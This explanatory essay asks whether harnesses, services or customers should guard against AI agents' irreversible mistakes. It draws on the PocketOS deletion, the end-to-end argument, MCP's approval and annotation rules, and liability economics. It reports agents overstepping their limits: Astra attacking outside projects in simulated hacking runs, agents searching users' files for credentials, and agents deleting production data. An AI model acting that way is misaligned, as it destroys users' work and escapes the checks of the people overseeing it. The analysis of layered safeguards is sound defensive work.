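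The UK AI Security Institute found that the wording of instructions made a large difference in simulated hacking exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked software projects outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out internet access. But rules aren't always enough, since PocketOS had also given its agent rules.

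A model may also lose track of instructions it received hours earlier in a long task. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them behaving as intended for longer. The company also says that improving on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour after release, though this kind of training is possible only after the incidents have happened.

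### One mistake in 100,000 actions

Suppose a future model makes one irreversible mistake in every 100,000 actions, and that agents running it take 10 million actions a day. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The expected number of mistakes is

10,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 100 a day.

The agent would seem very reliable to each user, because one that takes 1,000 actions a day would make a mistake only once every 100 days on average. After three months without a mistake, many people would stop checking, although the next action would be as risky as the first. OpenAI advises people to supervise GPT-5.6 when it works as a coding agent, particularly on long tasks. thezvi replies that "users are increasingly not supervising the work" and that this is the whole idea of an agent.

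Better training lowers the number of mistakes, but growing use raises it again. A model that makes 100 mistakes a day would still make 100 if it became ten times as reliable while people used it ten times as much.

Rates this low are also hard to verify. If a model fails with probability *p* on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 1/100,000, that chance drops to 5% at about 300,000 trials, so a tester would need about that many trials without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower than 1 in 100,000. If Astra had received no flags in its 54,218 simulated tasks, that would have shown only that the rate was probably below one in 18,000 tasks.

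The calculation treats mistakes as independent, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. A confusion like the one over home folders can affect many users within days of a release, or none for months until a change in their software triggers it.

The other safeguards reduce permanent losses even if training doesn't improve. In the example, a reviewer in the harness that stopped nine in ten of the mistakes would leave 10 a day. If services could restore the data in nine of those, one permanent loss a day would remain. This estimate also assumes that failures are independent, but a reviewer can easily misread the same vague request that the agent misread. A recovery period is less likely to fail at the same time, because it doesn't depend on how anyone interprets the request.

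### What others can rely on

The main argument for training safeguards into the model is that they apply wherever the model acts, including when it uses a laptop with no sandbox, an old API without soft delete, or a police web form for anonymous tips. They are especially valuable for actions that no service can reverse, such as sending an email to the wrong person.

But other companies can't easily check that protection. A service that receives a valid token usually doesn't know which model is behind the request, and many agents run on models whose developers may have done no such training. Even a builder who chooses the model must rely mostly on the developer's own tests, because outside testing can be brief. Apollo, for example, had three days with a near-final version of Astra.

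The protection also changes with each model. On OpenAI's measures, overreach became more common with GPT-5.6 in July and less common with GPT-6 Astra in September, though Astra still searched for credentials more often than Sol did. A customer who switches from Sol to Luna to save money gets a model that is worse at preserving people's work, even though the harness settings stay the same. Builders can repeat their own tests before changing models, and developers can help by publishing the same measures for each release. A hosting company can't run such tests before a change, because it may never learn that its customers' agents have changed models.

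## The end-to-end argument applied to agent mistakes

Network designers faced a similar question about who should guarantee a result. When a file crosses several machines and must arrive undamaged, any of them could be responsible for checking it. Saltzer, Reed and Clark argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984) that some functions need knowledge that only the programs at the two ends of a connection have, so the network between them can't provide those functions completely. A partial version in the network is at best "useful as a performance enhancement." This argument became a core principle of the internet.

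### Careful file transfer

Suppose computer A sends a file to computer B. A's disk may return bad data, a program may copy it wrongly, a memory chip may glitch, the network may lose or change part of the file, or one of the computers may crash halfway. A perfectly reliable network would prevent only one of these failures.

Saltzer and colleagues recommend a single check that covers them all. The owner stores the file with a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents. After the transfer, B reads the file back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A. If it differs from the stored checksum, A sends the file again. The computers need this check however reliable the network is, and once they have it, a more reliable network only reduces how often A has to resend the file.

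Programmers at M.I.T. once relied on a network's own checks instead of checking their files end to end. The network checked every packet of data on its way from one gateway (a computer that joins two networks) to the next, so they assumed that it was reliable. But nothing protected the data inside a gateway, and one faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it passed on. The checks on the links couldn't detect this because the damage happened between them. Over time the fault corrupted source files of an operating system, and their owners had to compare the files by hand with old printouts.

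Repairing some losses inside the network can still save a lot of resending. If the network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time (0.99^100), and a file of 1,000 messages almost never does. Designers can decide how much repair to build by weighing the effort against the resending it saves, since the final check ensures correctness either way.

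### An action has two ends

Saltzer and colleagues wrote nothing about AI agents, so applying their argument to deletions and emails is an extrapolation. Here, the required function is to do only what the customer meant. What the office manager meant by unused storage is known only at the customer's end, and the harness is the software closest to that end, so the argument favours putting the safeguard there. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) also gives the harness the central place, adapting complete mediation into a rule that "every model–world interaction passes through the harness."

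Supporters of checks in the service can use the same argument by treating the harness as an intermediary. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, notified senders when a message had reached the destination computer. This was of little use, because senders needed to know whether the program there had acted on the message, and only that program could confirm it. An agent's request likewise takes effect at the service, and only the service has the facts about what the request will destroy and whether anyone can restore it.

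Both sides are partly right, because each end of the action holds only part of the information the check requires. In a file transfer, either computer can calculate a checksum of the right file, but nobody can calculate one for what a customer meant. Even the customer may not fully know what they want, since users can't specify every permission before a task begins and new sub-goals appear along the way (*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, 2026).

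Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, try to define the missing check. They compare an agent to a compiler, which must preserve the meaning of a program while translating it, and propose four conditions:

- every action traces back to an instruction from the real user;
- sensitive data goes only where it is allowed to go;
- irrelevant or hostile text doesn't sway the agent's judgment;
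- every tool does only what its description promises.

They find that no existing defence meets all four conditions. But they designed those conditions with attacks in mind, and an honest mistake can satisfy every one of them. The agent could delete archive-2 while acting on the manager's real instruction, leaking nothing, reading no hostile text, and using a tool that works as described.

The 1984 paper's remedy of checking afterwards and trying again also assumes that the mistake can be undone. It works for a file transfer because A still has the original file, but after an irreversible deletion there is no original. A safeguard that catches only some mistakes is therefore worth more here than the phrase "performance enhancement" suggests, because it can prevent the loss of the only copy of the data, not just avoid a repeated transfer.

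Some checks don't depend on the customer's intent. If a motor on a scientific instrument breaks when it turns too far, the tool that controls it can enforce the limit on its own. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) advises building such limits into the tool rather than relying on the agent for physical safety. It also recommends guards in the harness to prevent simultaneous commands to vulnerable equipment.

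### Deleting a volume

At PocketOS, a complete check would have compared the staging task with the facts about the volume. Cursor would have had to get those facts from Railway, which had no information about the task.

The information can travel in either direction. The service can report what a deletion would destroy, and the harness or the customer can compare the report with the task. Careful file transfer works the same way, in that B reports what is on its disk and A makes the comparison. This suits volumes because the relevant facts are short and definite, such as the volume's name, the environments that use it and the number of backups.

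Alternatively, the harness could attach a condition to its request, such as "delete only if no production environment uses this volume," and the service would refuse if the condition didn't hold. This transmits only the intent that someone thought to state, but it doesn't depend on anybody reading a list. SWALLOW, a storage system that Saltzer and colleagues describe, solved a smaller problem in a similar way. Every write request named the object and its version, so the storage server could detect a repeated request without information about why the sender repeated it. Without such a label, a payment service can't distinguish an agent's accidental second payment from a deliberate one.

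The customer's end can complete the check before a volume is deleted, but only if the service tells the harness what is on the volume. The service can't complete the check alone because it has no reliable information about the task. If the check fails anyway, a recovery period at the service lets the customer notice that the reservations are gone and restore the volume, much as a file transfer can be checked afterwards and retried.

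### Sending an email

Suppose the manager asks the agent to send a salary list to the firm's accountant, and the agent picks another contact with a similar name. Before the email leaves, the customer's end already has the request, the recipient, the text and the attachment. The email provider can check the token and perhaps warn that the address is outside the firm. It occasionally knows something the harness doesn't, such as that an address is a mailing list with 4,000 members, but it can't work out which person the manager meant.

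The customer's end can therefore do nearly all of this check, and must do so before the email is delivered. The provider can add a short delay.

An experiment on tool calls in general supports putting this check where the user's intent is known. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) starts with software that checks the source of each value in a call, such as a recipient's address, and blocks values from untrusted sources. It then adds a comparison with a record of what the user asked for. In 50 artificial attacks, the values came from trusted sources but the user had never requested them. The source check alone stopped none of these attacks, and adding the comparison stopped them all.

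The result is somewhat inflated because the test supplied a correct record of the user's intent. A real harness has to infer that intent from the conversation, and Claude Code's reviewer sometimes gets it wrong. In a broader set of 200 attacks, 12% still succeeded against the fuller check, all by altering the content of a call. It may be easier for a harness to verify who will receive an email than whether its content is correct.

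### What a second safeguard adds

If neither end can catch every mistake, it is natural to want safeguards at both. How much the second safeguard helps depends on how many of the mistakes missed by the first it catches.

Suppose the harness misses 10% of mistakes and the service misses 5%. If the failures are independent, the service misses 5% of the mistakes that get past the harness, just as it does of any others. The share that gets past both is

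0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005, or 0.5%.

That is 5 mistakes in 1,000. But if the harness misses every mistake that the service misses, 50 in 1,000 get past both, and the harness catches nothing that the service wouldn't have caught alone. This could happen if both treat a valid token as sufficient authorization. For example, a harness that approves every request to a connected account and a service that accepts every valid token would both have allowed the PocketOS deletion.

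Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between 0.5% and 5%, though a pair in which each safeguard tends to catch what the other misses could do better than 0.5%. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the protection of equipment at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the causes that defeat two barriers at once from the failures that happen independently. In these terms, the share of mistakes that gets past both is

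P = *c* + (1 − *c*) × *h* × *s*,

where *c* is the share that a common cause carries past both safeguards, and *h* and *s* are the shares of the remaining mistakes that the harness and the service miss. Suppose a common cause accounts for 10 of every 1,000 mistakes. To keep the overall rates at 10% and 5%, the harness must miss another 90 of the remaining 990 and the service another 40. About 90 × 40/990 ≈ 4 of these get past both by chance, which makes about 14 in total. A cause that affects one mistake in a hundred has nearly tripled the number that get through.

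The gap grows with the number of safeguards. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail in one case in ten billion if their failures are independent, and in one case in ten if they always fail together.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured the overlap for safeguards that read an agent's proposed action. Yang tested the AgentTrust rules and several AI reviewers on 560 actions that should have been blocked.

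| Pair of safeguards | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI reviewer | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI reviewers | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Using AI reviewers from different companies gave no clear advantage. Adding rules for cloud services reduced the rules' misses by at least a fifth, but caught nothing the reviewers had missed. An agent builder who already has an AI reviewer would therefore probably gain more from a different kind of check than from a second reviewer.

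Yang concludes only that the tests detected no link between the failures of rules and reviewers, not that the two are independent. On another team's collection of risky commands, where every safeguard missed most cases, their failures overlapped much more. None of these tests included an attacker who adapted to the safeguards.

None of the safeguards that Yang tested was in a service, either. A recovery period should share fewer weaknesses with a reviewer in the harness than a second reviewer would, but it can still share some. For example, no program has read archive-2 for months, which makes its deletion look safe to the reviewer and its loss easy to miss during the recovery period.

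### Whom the customer can trust

The 1984 paper assumes that the two ends are reliable and want the same thing. In 2001, Clark, one of its three authors, and Marjory Blumenthal pointed out in a paper on rethinking the internet's design that users had become more diverse. *Future of End-to-End* (Kempf and Austein, 2004) reports that the debate had moved from where not to put functions to matters such as openness and user choice. *The End-to-End Argument and Application Design* (Clark and Blumenthal, 2011) then proposed a "trust-to-trust" version of the argument, in which a function belongs "at a point where it can be trusted to do its job," and the people the system serves decide which points those are.

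Clark and Blumenthal give the example of a person in St. Louis who moves a file from a computer in San Francisco to one in Boston. The person is the real end, and both computers are only acting for that person. By the same reasoning, the office manager is the real end, and the harness is an intermediary, like the service. They also write that "one actor's end is another actor's middle." The cloud company has its own interests to protect, and from its position the customer's harness is external.

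The harness has the customer's instructions, but the model inside it can misread them, which weakens the case for the harness. Clark and Blumenthal call users' inability to trust their own computers "the most corrosive problem for the end-to-end argument." They were thinking of spyware and restrictions that copyright holders impose, but an agent that searches its user's files for a token creates much the same problem.

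Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) apply the end-to-end argument to agents themselves in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*. They treat the agent as the end point and argue that an agent open to manipulation can't reliably block its own leaks. They propose placing a separate program beside each agent to check every outgoing request against rules the agent can't change. This is compatible with the 1984 paper, which accepts that a network may encrypt all traffic as a precaution against a misbehaving program that sends out secrets.

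Tran and colleagues claim that their design leaves no part of the job to other components. That is plausible for leaks, because a program that refuses to send the data has prevented the leak. It doesn't hold for deletions, because the separate program is a gateway on the customer's side and still depends on the service for information about what is on the volume. Tran and colleagues also concede that an attacker could mislead the program through the context that the agent supplies.

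Trust also depends on the task. A customer may trust a hosting company to keep deleted data for 48 hours without trusting it to judge which deletions were sensible. Clark and Blumenthal expect competition to keep providers trustworthy as long as users can leave, and they use email to show what can happen when users can't. Email normally works without confirmation from the recipient because the servers that relay it are very reliable. But a volunteer in Africa had to use a server that kept losing messages, so the volunteer and their correspondents started numbering their emails in the subject line and confirming each number by reply.

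A customer who can't easily leave a hosting company can build some protection by keeping copies elsewhere or putting a gateway in front of the API. Neither fully replaces a recovery period at the hosting company.

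## How the Model Context Protocol divides duties between hosts and servers

Many agents reach services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the standard that Railway's server for agents also follows. MCP defines the messages that pass between the customer's side and the service's side, so its designers had to decide which side does what. Developers download the main MCP software libraries almost half a billion times a month, according to the release post for the July 28 revision (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

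### One tool call

The official overview of the Model Context Protocol names three roles. The *host* is the application that runs the model, such as Codex or Claude Code, so it is usually the harness. The *client* is a connector inside the host that exchanges messages with a server. The *server* is a program that offers tools. The agent builder is responsible for the host and the client.

Suppose the office manager connects the agent to an MCP server run by the cloud company. The client first requests a list of tools. The server returns each tool's name, description and argument format, sometimes with labels describing its behaviour. The server can omit tools that the token doesn't authorise, so an agent without permission to delete disks is never offered a deletion tool.

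The host gives the list to the model, which picks "delete_disk" and fills in the identifier of archive-2. The host can then stop and ask the manager. If the host goes ahead, the client sends the server the tool's name, the arguments and the token. The server checks the token, deletes the disk and returns a result, which the host passes to the model.

The server and the service can belong to different companies, because anyone can write an MCP server that forwards requests to another company's API. Some servers run on the customer's computer and read a token from its settings, where an agent with shell access might find it.

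### Consent before a tool runs

The overview states that "Hosts must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool." However, this "must" is in lower case, and the same page says that words like "must" have their formal, binding meaning only in capitals.

The formal wording of the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) places firmer duties on servers than on clients. A person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call, and clients SHOULD ask the user to confirm sensitive operations. In standards documents, SHOULD allows exceptions for good reasons. Servers MUST validate all inputs, control access, limit how often callers use their tools and sanitise what they return, but none of these duties concerns what the user wanted.

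MCP's maintainers suggest that a host could skip confirmation for a tool that only reads data, so even they don't apply the consent rule to every call. Prompting for every call would also encourage people to approve by habit.

The overview says that MCP "cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level." An ordinary tool call, like a direct API request, includes no proof that anyone agreed to it.

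### Checking the token

Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires a server that supports authorization to check the client's access token and reject any token issued for a different server. If the token is valid but its scope is too narrow, the server should name the scope it needs. The client can then request a token with that scope, usually by sending the user to a login page. This procedure is called step-up authorization.

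A server could use this procedure as a rough confirmation step by leaving permission to delete out of the first token. The manager would then have to grant that permission before the agent's first deletion. But the second deletion would need no new approval, because the wider token remains valid.

WorkOS's *MCP* (2026) gives the example of an agent that calls "delete_production_database" three hours after the user granted the necessary scope. The server has no standard way to require the user to log in again before the deletion. WorkOS sells login software and so has an interest in pointing this out, but MCP's list of supported standards does omit the one designed for requiring a new login.

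Step-up authorization also works only if the host supports it. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (February 2026), a user reported that Cursor, the editor PocketOS used, didn't offer a way to approve a wider scope during a session. The user had to log out and grant consent again from the start.

The July revision tightened other parts of authorization. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), a client must now check which server issued an authorization response, if the response identifies it, and must not reuse its own credentials with another issuer. The maintainers are also phasing out an older method of registering clients automatically. These changes make it harder for an attacker to trick a client into using the wrong login server. They wouldn't have helped PocketOS, whose token was genuine and went to the right service.

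### Letting the server ask the user

Another change in July, which matters more for accidents, lets servers ask users questions without keeping a connection open. Servers have been able to ask questions since 2025 through a feature called *elicitation*, but it required a connection that stayed open. This was difficult for Supabase, the database host in the case of the 22 dropped tables, because its MCP server handles each request separately. In the Model Context Protocol release post, Supabase's head of product, Inian Parameshwaran, welcomes the new design because it lets tools check with the user before an action such as "a query that would delete data."

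Under the Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server can now respond to a tool call with "input required" and a question. The client gets an answer and resends the original request with the answer attached. For archive-2, the question could include the disk's size, the date a program last read it and whether a second copy exists. The manager could compare those facts with the task before the deletion.

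The server can also attach a sealed record of the request, which the client must return unchanged. The specification recommends including the user's identity, an expiry time and a digest (a short code computed from the request's arguments). An approval for archive-2 then wouldn't work for another disk. This resembles the one-time codes that a programmer suggested after the PocketOS deletion, but the server has to take extra steps to stop anyone from using the record twice.

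A server must not send a question unless the client has declared that it supports elicitation. If the client hasn't, the server must either refuse the deletion or carry it out unconfirmed. The July revision added an error code for a missing client capability, so a server can give the reason when it refuses, but the refusal would still break a customer's unattended cleanup script.

If the client does support questions, the server can withhold the deletion until it receives a yes, but it can't make sure that a person gave the answer. The specification lets the client gather answers "from the user or other sources." The Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results* describes the official Ruby library, where the client answers through a function that the host's developer supplies. That function would normally show the user a dialog box, but a developer could write one that always accepts.

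URL mode, added in November 2025, partly solves this problem. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026), the server directs the user to a web page outside the host. The client shows the address and asks for consent to open it, but the user's answers on the page go straight to the server. This is close to the approval by text message or email that Crane wanted.

WorkOS recommends this kind of approval for destructive actions. The specification forbids servers from using URL mode to authorise users' access to the server itself. WorkOS thinks confirming one deletion by an already authorised user is different, though the specification doesn't say so explicitly. An agent that controls the user's browser might also click the button itself, so the page would have to require something the agent lacks, such as a fingerprint.

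None of this would have saved the 22 tables, because the agent's Prisma command connected to the database directly instead of through an MCP server.

### Four labels and their defaults

A host that doesn't prompt the user before every tool call must decide which calls need a prompt. Since March 2025, MCP has offered four labels for this, called tool annotations. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 post by the protocol's maintainers, describes them. All four are optional, and a host should assume the worst when a label is missing.

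| Label | Question it answers | If missing, assume | Possible use by the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Does the tool leave its environment unchanged? | No | Skip the confirmation if yes |
| destructiveHint | Can it delete or overwrite things, rather than only add them? | Yes | Show a warning first |
| idempotentHint | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No | Retry after a failure if yes |
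| openWorldHint | Does it deal with people or systems outside a closed domain? | Yes | Check the output for hostile text |

The third label has become more important since July. If a connection breaks while a client is waiting for a result, the client can no longer recover the reply and has to send a new request with a new number. If an agent pays an invoice and the connection fails just after the payment goes through, repeating the call could pay the invoice twice, unless the payment service can recognise the duplicate itself.

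None of the labels covers whether an action can be undone. Deleting a disk is destructive even if the cloud company keeps the disk for 48 hours and can restore it. Sending an email only adds a message, so a developer could reasonably label it as not destructive, although nobody can recall the email once the recipient has read it. A host that warned users only about tools labeled destructive would therefore warn them before a reversible deletion, but not before the agent emailed a salary list to the wrong person.

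A fixed label also works poorly for a general-purpose tool. One of the specification's examples is a tool that runs any database query it receives. It can count customer records or delete them all, so its developer has to label it destructive. The label then gives the host no basis for treating the two queries differently.

### Why hosts must distrust the labels

The server's developer writes the labels, and the host can't see the code behind the tool. A malicious server could label a tool read-only and have it delete the user's files. According to the Model Context Protocol post, when the labels were still a proposal, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers thought they would be very useful if clients could trust them, but questioned what clients could do with labels they knew to be unreliable. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore all labels from untrusted servers, even a tool's display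 title.

As a compromise, the designers called every label a hint, required clients to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. MCP doesn't define which servers count as trusted. According to the maintainers, most clients trust any server the user has installed.

Spahr-Summers's objection is strongest against labels that mark a tool as safe. If a host skips a prompt because a tool is labeled read-only, it relies on that label being true. Acting on a warning label carries little risk, because the worst result is an unnecessary prompt, and a dishonest developer has no obvious reason to make a tool look more dangerous than it is.

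Honest developers can also get a label wrong. Someone who turned Prisma's old "migrate diff" command into an MCP tool might well have labelled it read-only without realising that it could wipe a database.

Each side therefore depends on the other. The server's developer is best placed to know what a tool does but can't make the host show a prompt. The host can stop any call made through its client, but it relies on the server's description to decide which calls to stop.

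### How Codex uses the labels

OpenAI's Codex requires approval based on labels that warn of risk, which are the safer ones to rely on. According to OpenAI's documentation, a tool labeled destructive always requires approval, even if it is also labeled read-only. OpenAI introduced this rule in a February 2026 code change, *require approval for destructive MCP tool calls*. The same change makes Codex ask for approval of non-destructive tools that both change something and reach outside systems, which should include an accurately labeled email tool.

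The approval doesn't have to come from a person, since users can send these requests to Auto-review or switch approvals off.

Missing labels are a bigger weakness. Vaughan (2026) reports in *The Writes Mode* that in Codex's "auto" setting, a tool without labels runs without a prompt, which is the opposite of MCP's cautious defaults. If that is right, a developer can avoid the prompt that an honest label would trigger by leaving the label off a deletion tool.

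A newer setting, "writes", reverses that incentive. Codex prompts the user for approval before every tool call unless the tool is labeled read-only, and one approval doesn't carry over to the next call. Developers who want fewer interruptions for their users therefore have to label their harmless tools. But because Codex relies on the read-only label, a deletion tool falsely labeled read-only would run without a prompt unless the developer had also marked it as destructive.

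### Hints and contracts

In their March post, the maintainers report that many servers still had no labels and that hosts differed in how strictly they followed the defaults. No client let users filter tools by label or showed the labels in its approval prompts. The maintainers attribute the uneven adoption partly to users wanting different things. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more labels than MCP has.

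The closest thing to such a filter was the read-only mode that GitHub, the code-hosting company, offers with its tools. About 17% of users had turned it on. Some of the others may have needed write access, because an agent can't open issues or propose code changes in read-only mode. Still, the low uptake suggests that making this protection optional will leave most users without it.

The maintainers distinguish a *hint* from a *contract*: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." A hint should still be useful if some servers get it wrong. A safeguard that fails whenever the hint is false needs a contract, which belongs in the authorization layer, the connection or the environment where the tool runs. For archive-2, a read-only label on a tool is a hint. A token that the cloud company won't accept for deletions is a contract, because the deletion fails even if the label is wrong and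 the host doesn't prompt for confirmation.

By this test, Codex's "writes" setting relies on a hint where a contract is needed, at least when it skips a prompt. Relying on the hint is reasonable if the customer runs the server or the server has a read-only token, but risky if the server has full access to production data.

### What MCP leaves open

Five proposals for new labels or related features were open in March. They included labels for secrets, unsafe output and data sensitivity, and most addressed attackers stealing information rather than accidental deletions.

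By May, the Model Context Protocol interest group on annotations had shortened its list of active proposals to four drafts. One, for preflight checks before a tool runs, could help with general tools like the one that runs any database query. The group was also still discussing whether labels should be able to change between calls and how they should relate to requirements for human approval. The protocol's July revision adopted none of the four proposals. It was still the newest revision in late November, when the maintainers were planning the next release cycle.

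The current specification settles a few questions of responsibility. A server that supports authorization must check the token itself, so its provider can't blame the host for an unauthorized deletion. Agent builders can't use a false label from an untrusted server to excuse a missing prompt, because the specification requires them not to trust such labels.

Individual companies still make most of the decisions that would have mattered at PocketOS. The agent builder chooses which calls need a person's approval and which servers to trust. The company behind the server chooses which scopes to offer, whether to ask before a deletion and what to do when the host can't relay the question. The customer chooses which servers to connect and how much access to grant.

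MCP's rules for tools also don't require a server to keep deleted data for any period. A cloud company could erase archive-2 as soon as it received a valid request and still follow them. The specification advises developers whose tools create temporary data to state in the tool's description how long the server keeps it, so that the model can take this into account. If the company offers a recovery period for deleted disks, it could state that in its deletion tool's description, which would give the model this information before it chooses a tool that deletes the manager's disk.

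## Assigning the duty to whoever can prevent the loss most cheaply

Since MCP doesn't require a recovery period, a cloud company can decide whether to build one. The company would pay for the programming and storage, but if it does nothing, its customers lose the data. Economists call a cost that a decision imposes on someone else an *externality*. One remedy from the economics of accidents is to make whoever can prevent a loss most cheaply pay for the loss if it happens, which gives them a reason to prevent it.

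### The cheapest cost avoider

American courts have a well-known formula for carelessness, which comes from a case about a barge loaded with flour, Judge Learned Hand's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The barge's attendant had gone ashore when a tug crew accidentally set it adrift, and it sank. In the formula, which Casebriefs' summary of the case quotes, a party is careless if it skips a precaution for which

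B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss.

A court needs at least rough estimates of all three numbers to apply the Hand test. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) propose the easier task of deciding who is in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the result. That party, the *cheapest cost avoider*, bears the loss whether or not it was careless, and decides for itself which precautions are worth taking. Sometimes one party is better at making the comparison and another at acting on it, and the court then has to weigh those advantages against each other.

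In Calabresi and Hirschoff's example, a worker uses a machine carelessly, but the employer may still be the cheapest cost avoider because it knows that workers are sometimes careless and can buy a machine that is harder to misuse. By this reasoning, PocketOS's carelessness with its token doesn't settle who should pay. A hosting company sees far more mistaken deletions than any one customer does, and it can change the API for all of them.

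Under this test, the duty can also fall on the person who knowingly takes the risk. A zoologist who enters a tiger's cage to study the animal may be better placed than its owner to judge whether the visit is worth the risk. A programmer who switches an agent to full-access mode, knowing what protection that removes, is in a similar position.

A warning may not be enough to shift the loss to the user. Calabresi and Hirschoff imagine a product that causes one user in a million to lose a leg. Users can't do much with a warning about that risk unless they can find out whether they are especially vulnerable and have an alternative product. The manufacturer, however, can look for a safer design. Railway's customers could respond to its warning about API deletions by keeping copies elsewhere, but they couldn't choose a token with narrower permissions because Railway didn't offer one.

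### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A hosting company has 100,000 customers, whose agents together make 20 mistaken deletions a year. Each deletion costs $50,000 on average, so the losses total $1 million a year.

The hosting company could keep deleted data for 48 hours. This would cost $100,000 to build, plus $4,800 a year to store 20 terabytes at $20 per terabyte per month. Alternatively, each customer could buy a separate backup for $50 a year, or the makers of the ten harnesses these customers use could each spend $200,000 on checks before deletions.

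| Measure | Who pays | First-year cost | Losses averted per year | Cost per dollar averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48-hour recovery period | Hosting company | $104,800 | $900,000 (90%) | $0.12 |
| Separate backups | Customers | $5,000,000 | $950,000 (95%) | $5.26 |
| Checks in ten harnesses | Agent builders | $2,000,000 | $600,000 (60%) | $3.33 |

The recovery period is by far the cheapest, and would be even if the estimates were quite wrong. It would pay for itself in the first year even if the average mistake cost about $5,800 instead of $50,000. In later years, when the company pays only for storage, it would pay for itself even if the average mistake cost about $270. Railway extended its recovery period to API deletions within a week of the PocketOS incident, which suggests the work was modest, although it already had the feature in its dashboard.

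The table leaves out the inconvenience to customers who meant to delete something. If they made a million such deletions a year and the wait cost them an average of 80 cents each time, that would cancel the first-year gain of $795,200. The wait costs almost nothing for most temporary disks, but it can be expensive for a company that has to erase personal data quickly.

Backups look like a poor purchase for the average customer, who has a 1 in 5,000 chance of a mistaken deletion each year and so an expected loss of $10. But some customers have much more valuable data. A $50 backup that averts 95% of losses is worth buying if

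0.95 × L/5,000 > 50,

which means a potential loss of more than about $263,000. The customer is best placed to judge whether its own data is worth that much. If the hosting company already has a recovery period that averts 90% of losses, the threshold rises to about $2.6 million. These thresholds count only mistaken deletions by agents. Since backups also protect against other dangers, such as the hosting company going out of business, they are worth buying at lower values too.

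Comparing the total cost of these measures with their total benefit can be misleading. Harvard's *Legal Theory* illustrates this with a roof that sparks might set on fire. A first coat of fireproof paint costs $30 and reduces the expected damage from $100 to $10. A second coat also costs $30 and removes the remaining $10. The second coat costs $20 more than it saves, even though the two coats together cost $60 and avert $100 of expected damage.

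In the hosting example, the recovery period leaves $100,000 of losses a year. If harness checks catch 60% of those, the ten builders would spend $2 million to prevent $60,000 of losses at this company. If the builders had added their checks first, $400,000 of losses would remain, and the recovery period would still prevent $360,000 of them for $104,800.

### Why customers don't just pay for it

In 1960, the economist Ronald Coase argued that if people could bargain without any cost, they would reach an efficient arrangement whoever the law made responsible. In the example, the recovery period saves the average customer $9 a year and costs about $1.05 per customer. Customers would pay the company to build it if they had to bear the losses, and the company would build it to save money if it had to bear them instead.

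Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, point out that this argument assumes everyone has perfect knowledge and negotiation costs nothing, including the cost of excluding people who would benefit without paying. Nobody will negotiate with a hosting company over $9 a year, and each customer would rather let the others pay. Third parties, such as the people renting cars through PocketOS's customers, are even less likely to reach a bargain.

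Competition could partly replace bargaining if customers chose hosting companies partly by how they handle deletions, but many customers probably don't look into this until they have lost something. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), which summarises discussions among Singapore lawyers, warns that leaving the allocation of risk to the market may lead consumers and others with little bargaining power to accept most of it.

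Calabresi and Melamed also suggest that when nobody can tell who the cheapest cost avoider is, the cost should fall on whoever can most easily get the right party to act. This favours putting the cost on companies rather than individual customers, because a hosting company can approach ten agent builders much more easily than 100,000 customers can organise to approach anyone.

### An email instead of a disk

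Now suppose that, instead of deleting data, the same customers' agents send 20 emails a year to the wrong person, again at a cost of $50,000 each. Once the recipient has read the email, neither a recovery period nor a backup can prevent any of the loss.

The email provider could hold every message for 48 hours before sending it. But if customers send 100 million messages a year and the wait costs them 10 cents per message, the delay would cost $10 million to prevent at most $1 million in losses. A one-minute delay would cost far less. If somebody noticed 5% of mistakes within that minute, the delay would save $50,000 a year.

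Checks in the harness are now the most promising measure, because the harness can compare the recipient with the task. If they still catch 60% of mistakes, they prevent $600,000 in losses a year. That doesn't justify spending $2 million to protect one provider's customers, but the same checks work with every email provider. With four providers of this size, they would prevent $2.4 million in losses a year, so the duty moves from the service to the agent builder.

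Customers can also send messages themselves after the agent drafts them. This takes little effort for a salary list but is tedious for a thousand appointment reminders. It also requires the provider to offer a token that permits drafting but not sending.

### How far each fix reaches

A recovery period at one service protects against mistakes by any harness that calls it, including future ones, and by scripts and people who click the wrong button. A check in one harness protects the user's own computer as well as every service the harness calls.

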